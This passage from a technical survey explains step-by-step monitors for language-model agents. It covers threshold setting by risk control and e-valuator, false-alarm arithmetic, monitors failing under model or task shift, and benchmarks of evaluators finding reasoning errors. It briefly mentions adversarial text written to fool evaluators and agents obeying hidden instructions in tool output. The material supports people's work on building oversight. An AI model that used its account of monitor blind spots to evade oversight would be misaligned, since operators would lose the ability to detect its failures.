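These figures assume independent errors. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If the false-alarm rate is $p$ at each of $n$ steps, the share of runs with at least one false alarm lies between $p$ and $np$. For 30 steps at 2%, that share is 2% if the same runs trigger the monitor at every step, and 60% if no run triggers it more than once. Designers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole runs.

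A monitor's designers also have to decide whether to measure false alarms per attempt or per task. Suppose an agent makes ten good attempts at each task, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. About 40% of tasks would then produce at least one false alarm. People who review alarms task by task would see that 40% rate, even though the rate in a test on single attempts would be 5%.

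### Rules for combining ratings

The fixed-threshold rule amounts to tracking the lowest rating so far. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) likewise flags a whole response if any one of its steps looks too doubtful. Other rules multiply the ratings, average them, or keep a *cumulative sum* of how far they fall short of a reference value $k$:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + k - s_t), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

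Low ratings raise this sum and high ratings lower it, but never below zero. The table compares the rules on three invented runs, with $k = 0.75$.

| Run | Ratings | Lowest | Product | Average | Peak cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9, then 0.6 five times | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.95 forty times | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0 |

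The lowest rating identifies the single bad step in run A but is less suited to run B, where no step looks terrible but the ratings stay mediocre.

The product gives run C almost the same score as run A, although every step in run C has a high rating. Each rating below 1 shrinks the product, so a fixed threshold will flag any run that goes on long enough. The geometric mean, which is the $t$-th root of the product after $t$ steps, removes this effect. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) compared the product and the geometric mean as ways to choose among complete solutions. Deleting steps from solutions changed the choice more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of evaluator and benchmark.

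A running average has the opposite weakness, because one disastrous step after many good ones barely lowers it. After 49 steps rated 0.9, a rating of zero lowers the average only to 0.88.

The cumulative sum, introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, is a standard tool for detecting changes. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, it would flag run B at the last step and would not flag run A. It also lets a run recover: the sum in run A falls from 0.55 to 0.10 after the bad step. This suits models that correct themselves, but the method is poor at catching a single disastrous action. In the formal version, each step adds the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is after the change than before it. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses that version to find the point where a model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence. According to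 the paper, a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

Accumulating evidence takes time, and many runs end soon after a failure begins. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared a monitor that accumulates signs of unusual behaviour with one that looks at each step separately. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, but only 9 points higher when the run ended within three. The monitors differed in other ways too, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap. In a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset.

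The right rule also depends on what the ratings estimate. Multiplying makes sense if each rating is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps were. If the ratings estimate the chance of eventual success, multiplying counts the same doubt repeatedly. Three ratings of 0.5 would give 0.125, although the run still has an even chance of success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found this distinction in practice when ranking complete solutions. The last rating worked better than the product or the lowest rating for evaluators trained on sampled continuations, but worse for those trained on judgements by people or language models. A monitor can't wait for the last rating, so it has to use the latest one. Comparing every new rating with the same threshold is equivalent to using the lowest-so-far rule.

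### Setting a threshold by risk control

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold $\lambda$ using *risk control*, a family of methods for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit. The operator collects *calibration runs*, runs with known outcomes from the same model and the same kind of tasks. "Calibration" here means setting the threshold, and the ratings need not be calibrated probabilities.

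Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ good calibration runs in which some rating falls below $\lambda$, and let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false alarm rate. *Conformal risk control* picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies a slightly stricter version of the limit:

$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

If the monitor raises an alarm in $k$ of the $n$ runs, the condition becomes $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. With 99 good runs and a 5% limit, $k$ can be at most 4. The operator can note the lowest rating in each good run, sort these 99 numbers, and set $\lambda$ to the fifth lowest, so that four of the runs contain a rating below it.

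This works because a new good run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the operator ranks it with the other 99. It triggers a false alarm only if it lands in the bottom five, which happens 5% of the time. Each run contributes a single number, so the calculation already accounts for repeated looks, regardless of how long the runs are or how the errors within them are related.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the true false alarm rate can be higher with a particular set. With 99 good runs and no tied ratings, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 5%, so a rate of 8% would not be surprising.

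Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method. For each possible $\lambda$, it computes an *upper confidence bound* $U(\lambda, n, \delta)$, a number that the actual false alarm rate exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. It then picks the largest $\lambda$ for which $U(\lambda, n, \delta) \le \alpha$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the resulting threshold keeps the actual false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for at least 95% of calibration sets, but the monitor is less sensitive.

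Risk control can also limit missed detections. To do this, the operator picks the smallest $\lambda$ that flags enough of the bad calibration runs and accepts the resulting false alarm rate.

### Likelihood ratios and e-valuator

A fixed threshold ignores the pattern of the ratings. Two low ratings in a row may be much stronger evidence of failure than one, and a low rating at the first step may mean something different from a low rating at the tenth. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, replace the raw rating with a number that measures how much the whole sequence so far resembles a bad run:

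$$M_t = \frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability (or density) of the sequence among runs that fail, and $p_1$ is the same quantity among runs that succeed. The ratio starts at 1 and rises when the ratings are more typical of failure than of success.

In a simplified example, an evaluator has only two ratings, "low" and "high", and its ratings are independent from step to step. It rates 10% of steps low in good runs and 40% in bad runs. Each low rating multiplies the likelihood ratio of a bad run to a good run by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each high rating multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

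| Step | Rating | Ratio $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 4 |
| 2 | Low | 16 |
| 3 | High | 10.7 |
| 4 | Low | 42.7 |

Sadhuka and colleagues begin with a rule that raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. For a 5% limit ($\alpha = 0.05$), this threshold is 20, and the run in the table crosses it at step 4.

Betting helps explain why good runs rarely get that far. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a bettor who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it at every step on the claim that something is wrong. In a good run of the example, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 0.67 = 1$, so the bets are fair and the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 can therefore get there in at most 5% of good runs, because a larger share would by itself bring the average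 wealth above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds for runs of any length, so the operator can check after every step without a further correction.

In a bad run, the average multiplier is $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 0.67 = 2$, so the ratio tends to grow, although high ratings sometimes lower it. A typical bad run would need roughly ten steps to reach 20. Sadhuka and colleagues cite a proof that, when the run is bad, no other series of fair bets makes the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grow faster on average.

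In practice nobody knows $p_0$ and $p_1$, and real ratings in a run depend on each other. E-valuator gets round this with a classifier for each step $t$, which takes all the ratings so far and estimates the probability $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If $\pi_1$ is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}.$$

For example, if 60% of runs succeed overall and the classifier gives this run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is $(0.8/0.2) \times (0.6/0.4) = 6$. The second factor adjusts for how common success is, so that the ratio reflects only the evidence in the ratings. Simple logistic regression worked well enough as the classifier in the experiments.

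Estimated ratios no longer correspond to exactly fair bets, and the $1/\alpha$ rule loses its guarantee. E-valuator therefore sets the final threshold from data. It uses half of the calibration runs to train the classifiers. In the other half, it records the highest $M_t$ that each good run ever reaches and sorts these maxima. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ maxima, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

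$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k) \le \delta.$$

This gives the same kind of guarantee as the upper confidence bound. With 100 good runs and $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 99, so only one of the calibration runs may exceed the threshold, whereas conformal risk control would allow four.

With too few good runs, no threshold qualifies. The most reassuring result a calibration set can give is no false alarm at all, and if the true rate were 5%, this would still happen with probability $0.95^n$. That probability is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. A monitor with $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ therefore needs at least 59 good calibration runs, and in general

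$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

A 1% limit with the same confidence requires 299 good runs. Only good runs count, so at Mistral-7B's success rate of 26%, an operator would have to label about 227 runs to get 59 good ones. The most extreme of those 59 sets the threshold, so one odd run can make the monitor almost useless.

Repeated runs of similar tasks don't solve the problem, because runs from one task template are not independent. Gao tested agents on business software and grouped the runs by template for this reason. That left 23 good calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. The monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao did not count its false alarm rate of zero as a success.

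### Tests of the two approaches

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of questions, using runs from two tool-using agents and the model Claude Sonnet 4. For the agents, Claude Haiku 3.5 read the work after every tool call and output a probability of success. For Claude Sonnet 4, the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd* supplied the ratings. The researchers split the runs at random 50 times, each time using 20% for calibration and the rest for testing.

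On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages, a limit of 40% on false alarms gave these results:

| Monitor | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the raw rating falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw ratings with a threshold set from good runs | 12% | 36% |

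The first two monitors exceeded the limit. Of the two that stayed within it, e-valuator caught more than twice as many failures but also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show how much better it would be at the same false alarm rate. A limit of 40% is also far too loose for most uses.

Another test measured how much computation a monitor could save by stopping flagged runs. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset. E-valuator stopped enough runs to save 16% of the tokens, and accuracy fell to 49%. The competing monitors used more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy because they stopped runs late. At this setting, e-valuator did barely better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would save about as many tokens and still solve about 48% of the problems. Its best reported result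 kept 90% of the original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

Schirmer and colleagues later compared e-valuator with their fixed thresholds, using the same ratings and calibration runs for both. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved MATH problems, a newer process reward model rated the steps, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked the final answers. The fixed threshold with an upper confidence bound detected about as many failures as e-valuator with its data-based threshold. Conformal risk control, which has a weaker guarantee, detected more failures than the upper confidence bound. The $1/\alpha$ version of e-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B, which confirms that estimated ratios are not safe with that rule.

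The fixed thresholds also raised alarms much earlier than e-valuator, after about half of the steps on average. This average covers only the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches additional failures near the end will look slower even if it is just as fast on the others. Part of the difference may therefore come from which failures the average includes.

The two papers report conflicting results on almost the same comparison. The last monitor in the HotpotQA table is a fixed threshold with a high-probability guarantee, much like the upper-confidence-bound monitor that later matched e-valuator. The quality of the ratings may explain the difference. A common measure of quality is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen good run gets a better rating than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The evaluators in the earlier study scored only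 0.59 to 0.70, and combining several ratings can help more when each one is that weak.

The experiments on harmful content fit this explanation. In one, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. No monitor caught more than 80% of the harmful conversations, and e-valuator caught the most. In the other, the classifier had been trained on the same kind of data and could judge unfinished text. Detection was close to 100%, and the fixed thresholds did best. A direct test would keep the tasks the same and change only the evaluator.

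### Cheaper ratings and coarser ratings

Running a second model at every step takes time and money, but the model that generates the text already produces a probability for every token. Schirmer and colleagues tried rating each step by the lowest log-probability of any token in it, for Mistral-7B on MATH. With a false alarm limit near 30%, monitors based on the process reward model caught more than 90% of the failures, and monitors based on token probabilities caught about half. One likely reason is that token probabilities also depend on wording, so an unusual choice of words can lower a step's rating, while a step with a wrong equation can still get a high one.

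The number of different values a rating can take also matters. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on records of agents' actions to predict whether a run would fail within a chosen number of steps. They used the highest risk score in each successful run to set the alarm threshold, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. Depending on the benchmark, the monitor caught 56 to 93% of failures on average, and its actual false alarm rate was about 7 to 13%.

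A simpler version sorts each run's history into a small number of states, each with a single risk score. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, this version ranked risks nearly as well as the network but never raised an alarm. The calibration set contained 136 successful runs, and the limit allowed at most 12 of them to exceed the threshold. Between 15 and 62 of them had passed through the highest-risk state, so a threshold low enough to flag even that state would have broken the limit.

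Tree of Thoughts labels can have the same problem, since three ratings allow only ten totals. Suppose 15% of good runs receive "impossible" three times at some step. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the total is the lowest possible would exceed a 10% limit on false alarms, and no stricter threshold exists. Token probabilities for the labels would give finer ratings. The designer could also require two such totals in a row, or use a cumulative sum. Language models tend to state round numbers, and the resulting coarse ratings may also explain why the fixed threshold in the HotpotQA test produced only 12% false alarms when the limit allowed 40%.

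### Calibrated ratings and false alarms

All this is necessary even when ratings are calibrated. If a rating of 0.01 means a 1% chance of success, raising an alarm only at or below 0.01 does not guarantee that false alarms stay within 1%. Sadhuka and colleagues give a counterexample, which is easiest to follow with 100,000 runs.

| Rating | Runs | Good runs | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | Yes |
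| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | No |

The ratings are perfectly calibrated, since 0.5% of the first group and 50% of the second succeed. But the monitor raises an alarm in 495 of the 995 good runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

Calibration limits the share of *flagged runs* that are good, which is 0.5% here. The false alarm rate is the share of *good runs* that the monitor flags, so it also depends on the number of good runs. Almost every run in this example fails, so the few good runs that are flagged make up a large share of all good runs. Checking each run repeatedly raises the false alarm rate further. In the experiments, recalibrating the ratings did not keep false alarms within the limit either.

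### When failures are rare

Fewer than half of the alarms were right in the earlier example where 10% of runs failed, and that share falls as failures become rarer. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and the monitor detects 90% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 runs, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 good runs, so only about 15% of its alarms are right.

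For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, an operator needs more than 300 good calibration runs. The monitor also has to keep detecting failures at a much stricter threshold.

AUROC gives little indication of how well a monitor will detect failures under a low false-alarm limit, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one of ten attempts. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports a similar gap on the outside collection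 of agent runs. Its monitor had an AUROC of about 0.75 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% limit, about what random alarms would achieve.

### Changes after calibration

All of these guarantees assume that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. Changing the model can break that assumption. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor calibrated on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs when another, Llama-3.1-8B, did the same tasks with the same tools. Recalibrating the monitor on runs from the new model raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.89. Changing the evaluator, prompt or tools could make a monitor similarly unreliable, since each can shift the ratings.

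A change in tasks alone can push a monitor's false alarm rate above its set limit. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, the agent stayed the same but the calibration and test sets contained different user tasks. One monitor with a 10% limit raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 19%. If both sets had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

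A guarantee for all runs together can also hide large differences between groups of runs. In the same test, a monitor that used only text and other visible information had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall, but 14% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. A separate threshold for each group would help, but would require enough good calibration runs from every group.

Designers can weaken the guarantee by trying many evaluators or rules on the calibration runs and keeping the one that looks best. The threshold then partly reflects luck with those runs. They can avoid this by setting the threshold on fresh runs after making all the other choices. Adversaries are a harder problem, because text written to fool the evaluator produces runs unlike the ones used for calibration.

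The betting method can help detect such changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies it to a model's calibration. The test multiplies together the evidence, gathered over time, that the stated probabilities no longer match the outcomes, and it raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a similar test to determine whether an AI judge or the system it judges has changed. A common alternative, repeatedly applying an ordinary significance test to recent data, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged data streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. The betting test raised false alarms in about 3% and detected 83% to 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and the kind of change.

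Checking a step monitor in this way requires a continuing supply of runs with known outcomes. If the operator stops every flagged run, they can't measure the false alarm rate, because they never learn which runs would have succeeded. The operator can let a random sample of flagged runs continue where that is safe, or replay them in a test environment where a bad action does no harm.

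## How well evaluators detect errors in reasoning

An alarm can be no more reliable than the ratings that trigger it, and how reliable those are depends partly on the evaluator's task. An evaluator judging a finished answer reads the whole solution and gives one verdict. An evaluator locating the first error must also identify the step where it occurs. Predicting failure from a partial solution

requires judging what the model is likely to do next, which may not be clear from the text so far. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that recognising wrong answers and finding faulty steps are different abilities, and recommends measuring both.

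### GPT-4 as a checker of finished answers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 judges finished solutions to the Game of 24. The test set contained four expressions for each of 1,000 puzzles (a correct one, one with a single wrong operation, one with a single wrong number, and a random one), plus 100 expressions that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 had to give the value of each expression and say whether it was a correct solution.

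| Expression | Right value | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| One wrong operation | 47.5% | 92.1% |
| One wrong number | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Random | 48.8% | 95.5% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 55% | 71% |

Overall, GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of the wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of the correct ones. These are the paper's false positive and false negative rates. For a monitor, which looks for errors, they correspond to a detection rate of 89.6% and a false alarm rate of 20.7%.

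The detection rate overstates GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic. GPT-4 miscalculated about half of the wrong expressions, but its verdict was usually still right because a miscalculation rarely gives exactly 24. It calculated 60.3% of the random expressions correctly when the prompt didn't mention the target, compared with 48.8% when it also had to check for 24. A designer could therefore ask the model only for the value and let ordinary code compare it with 24.

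GPT-4 did worst on the expressions it had written itself, misjudging 29 of 100. The totals imply that in at least 25 of those 29 cases it accepted a wrong expression, which is at least a quarter of the wrong expressions it wrote. The sample is small, but the result suggests that tests with planted errors can overstate how well an evaluator catches the mistakes a model makes on its own.

GPT-4 judged expressions much more accurately when the prompt told it to think step by step before giving a verdict. It accepted only 0.2% of the wrong expressions and rejected 4.3% of the correct ones. It also used 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of checking.

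The improvement was much smaller on graph colouring, a task in which linked points must have different colours. GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct colourings, often because it invented a link between two points of the same colour. With step-by-step reasoning, it still rejected 60.2%.

Evaluator errors matter when a model uses its own verdicts to decide whether to try again. GPT-4 solved 5% of a set of hard Game of 24 puzzles in one attempt. When it checked its own answers and retried for up to 15 rounds, it solved 3%. It solved 32% with step-by-step checking and 38% when an exact program checked its answers.

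Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 150 times and had the program pick out any correct answer. This solved 70% of the puzzles, close to the 74% that Tree of Thoughts solved at a similar cost. A language model is a poor substitute for a program on tasks where the program can check the result exactly.

### Solvable puzzles declared impossible

The Tree of Thoughts value prompt requires a model to judge whether any solution exists, which takes more than the arithmetic needed to check an expression. Reasoning models from 2025 still often got this wrong. In *Large Language Models in Numberland*, Rahman (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 two sets of solvable games. It solved 73% of the easier set and 27% of the harder one, where it often answered that no solution existed.

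*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) repeated the test in June 2025 with three other reasoning models, which were not allowed to run code.

| Model | Easier games solved | Harder games solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

The most common mistake was again concluding that a solvable game had no solution. Rahman and Mishra don't give a separate rate for this mistake, so the results don't show how often an "impossible" label would be a false alarm. The results do suggest that a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a game is unsolvable, even for a model that can reason at length.

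The models received 25 games in one prompt, and after declaring one game impossible, they were more likely to declare later ones impossible. Earlier verdicts could similarly influence an evaluator that rates many steps in the same conversation. Rating each step in a fresh conversation would prevent this.

These results are for models from mid-2025. The ban on code made the task artificially hard, because a short program can try every sequence of operations.

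### Locating the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test for finding the first wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models, to mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The evaluator must name the earliest step with an error or conclude that there is none. Later steps don't count because a step can follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it debatable whether that step is an error.

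Three experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution with the help of the reference answers. If they disagreed, up to two more experts labelled it. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its label, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The remaining errors are probably clearer than those a monitor would have to detect in practice.

The score combines two rates. If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the evaluator names exactly the right step, and $c$ is the share of correct solutions that it passes, then

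$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

Unlike the ordinary F1 score, this *balanced F1* does not depend on how many of the solutions are faulty. An evaluator that passes everything has $a = 0$ and scores zero. For a monitor, $1-c$ is the false alarm rate. The detection rate can be higher than $a$, because an alarm at the wrong step counts as a miss here.

The first results, on a scale of 0 to 100, favoured models that reason before they judge:

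| Evaluator | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd process reward model | 31.5 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |

One test case asks for an angle $n$ between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then gives the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$. QwQ, an open reasoning model, expressed doubt about this identity, tested it with 30°, and got opposite signs on the two sides. A process reward model that outputs a score immediately cannot run such a test.

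Trained evaluators later improved. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger process reward model, reached 78.3. In a 2026 comparison by Gan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result on ProcessBench, helped by extra large-scale step labels, but their own model beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems.

### Harder proofs

A high score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can check the work of stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support, or built on an earlier mistake.

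The three tests used the same solutions, so the tasks can be compared directly. For the whole-answer verdict, an answer counts as correct only if every step is correct.

| Evaluator | Whole answer | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 21.3 |

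All five evaluators were better at judging the whole answer than at locating the first error. GPT-5 scored 20 points lower at locating the error and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33 points lower, so a monitor can be right that a solution is faulty and still point a reviewer to the wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. Among trained process reward models, UniversalPRM-7B was the best at judging every step, with a score of 60.3.

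Pandit and colleagues found that weak evaluators marked nearly every step as correct. They also report *balanced accuracy*, the plain average of the two rates that balanced F1 combines, so both rates can be calculated from the two scores. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but flagged only about 14% of the wrong ones. A monitor built on it would raise few false alarms, mainly because it would rarely flag any step.

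*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same solutions, scoring every step with a prompt that asks for a list of specific defects and their severity.

| Evaluator | Balanced F1, every step |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 |

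Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower here than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the original test, but the prompts differ, so this doesn't show that the newer model is a worse evaluator. An evaluator that lists defects may name only the initial mistake, while the labels also count every step that depends on it as an error. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5.

Opus 4.6 was right about 81.7% of the steps it flagged but found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. The open model gpt-oss-120b also missed many errors, and no single copy scored above 69.3. Three copies did much better when each listed defects independently and they then debated the lists under a moderator that wasn't shown the problem or the solution. The debate cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus 4.6.

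Most of the gain came from pooling the lists, because different copies found different errors. Combining everything that any copy flagged gave much of the benefit without a debate. Majority voting found only 38 to 63% of the wrong steps across the groups of models in the study, because the copies often flagged different steps. A monitor that waits for several evaluators to flag the same step may therefore miss many errors.

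### Long chains of reasoning

Modern reasoning models write much longer texts than a typical exam solution, with false starts and corrections. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 such texts on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens each. GPT-4 divided each text into sections that cover a subtask, and graduates in the relevant fields marked whether each section was correct and useful. The researchers selected texts likely to contain errors, so the collection isn't representative of ordinary use.

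On DeltaBench, evaluators had to find every faulty section of a text. The score was the ordinary F1, calculated for each text and then averaged. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2. Early reasoning models had no advantage, and o1-preview scored below GPT-4o mini. On ProcessBench, by contrast, o1-mini was far ahead.

He et al. couldn't reuse process reward model thresholds from shorter solutions because the scores were distributed so differently. They instead flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. If the scores were normally distributed, this rule would flag about 16% of sections no matter how many were wrong.

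Results from 2026 are better but still modest. Wang, Singh and colleagues measured scores of 43.4 for Opus 4.6 and 47.9 for three copies of gpt-oss-120b, using DeltaBench's own scoring.

It can also be hard to tell where an error begins. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a mistaken step may look plausible until a later step reveals its consequences. An evaluator that reads in order may then reject the later step instead of the original mistake. The monitor would still have detected an error, but returning to the point just before the rejected step would leave the original mistake in place.

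Evaluators can also raise false alarms that spread to later steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an evaluator that wrongly rejected the statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, because it had looked up a similar but different claim and treated that as a refutation. It then flagged 18 steps in a row because they depended on the rejected statement. Adding these flags in a cumulative sum would overstate the evidence, since they all came from one mistake.

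Because expert labels are expensive, some tests use planted errors. *PRMBench* (2025) has 83,456 step labels, which its developers produced with language models and human filtering. For *ReasoningLens* (2026), GPT-5.4 inserted chosen types of error into long texts that it had judged sound. Planting errors gives developers control over rare kinds of error, but the planted errors may not resemble those that models make naturally, as Pandit and colleagues caution.

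### Finding errors and predicting failure

Even a monitor that found every error would predict wrong answers poorly on hard problems, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct final answer. Zheng and colleagues counted how many solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step.

| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
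| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

If a run counts as successful when its final answer is correct, these percentages are the false alarm rates of a perfect error detector. On Omni-MATH, it would flag more than half of the successful runs.

A similar pattern appears with a newer model. Wang, Singh and colleagues collected 1,920 attempts by the open model nemotron-3-super at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 80% of the attempts were correct. A jury of four other open models flagged 372 of the 384 wrong attempts (a 96.9% detection rate) and 505 of the 1,536 correct ones (a 32.9% false alarm rate). Of all the attempts it flagged, 42% were wrong.

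The severity of the defects also helps distinguish wrong attempts from correct ones. Wrong attempts averaged 2.31 defects that the jury called fatal, compared with 0.17 for correct attempts. An alarm for fatal defects alone would probably be more selective. However, the jury read each completed attempt, including the final solution, so these figures don't measure how early it could have predicted failure.

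The e-valuator experiments tested prediction from partial solutions directly, and their weak AUROC values are less encouraging. Those experiments used older evaluators than those in the jury, so the gap in results reflects the models as well as the task.

Forecasts of success can also help locate errors. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares the scores at the end of consecutive steps and treats a large enough drop as an error. The cut-off came from the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, and a drop of the same size could mean something different on harder problems.

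The timing of errors, at least, favours monitoring. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors occurred in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the harder sets. An evaluator that recognised these errors immediately would often catch them early enough to keep much of the run from being wasted.

### A monitor that reads reasoning as it appears

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that runs alongside a reasoning model and checks each step as it arrives. A step ends at a blank line or after 512 tokens. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt and no special training. It receives the problem and everything written so far, but judges only the newest step.

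For each step it returns:

- a yes-or-no verdict on whether the step contains an error
- the type of error
- a confidence from 0 to 1
- a quotation that shows where the error is
- a short explanation

The prompt defines six types of error: misreading the task, committing a logical fallacy, miscalculating, looping, drifting off the subject, and jumping to a conclusion. It also includes a rule against flagging guesses or questions, such as "Maybe X is true". Without this rule, a monitor could easily mistake ordinary exploration for error.

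The main test used 600 faulty runs. Two thirds came from deliberate attacks, such as prompts that plant a wrong answer or push the model into an endless loop. With Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator, the monitor located the first bad step in 92% of the runs and identified the type of error correctly in 87.3%. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM located the first bad step in 74.3%.
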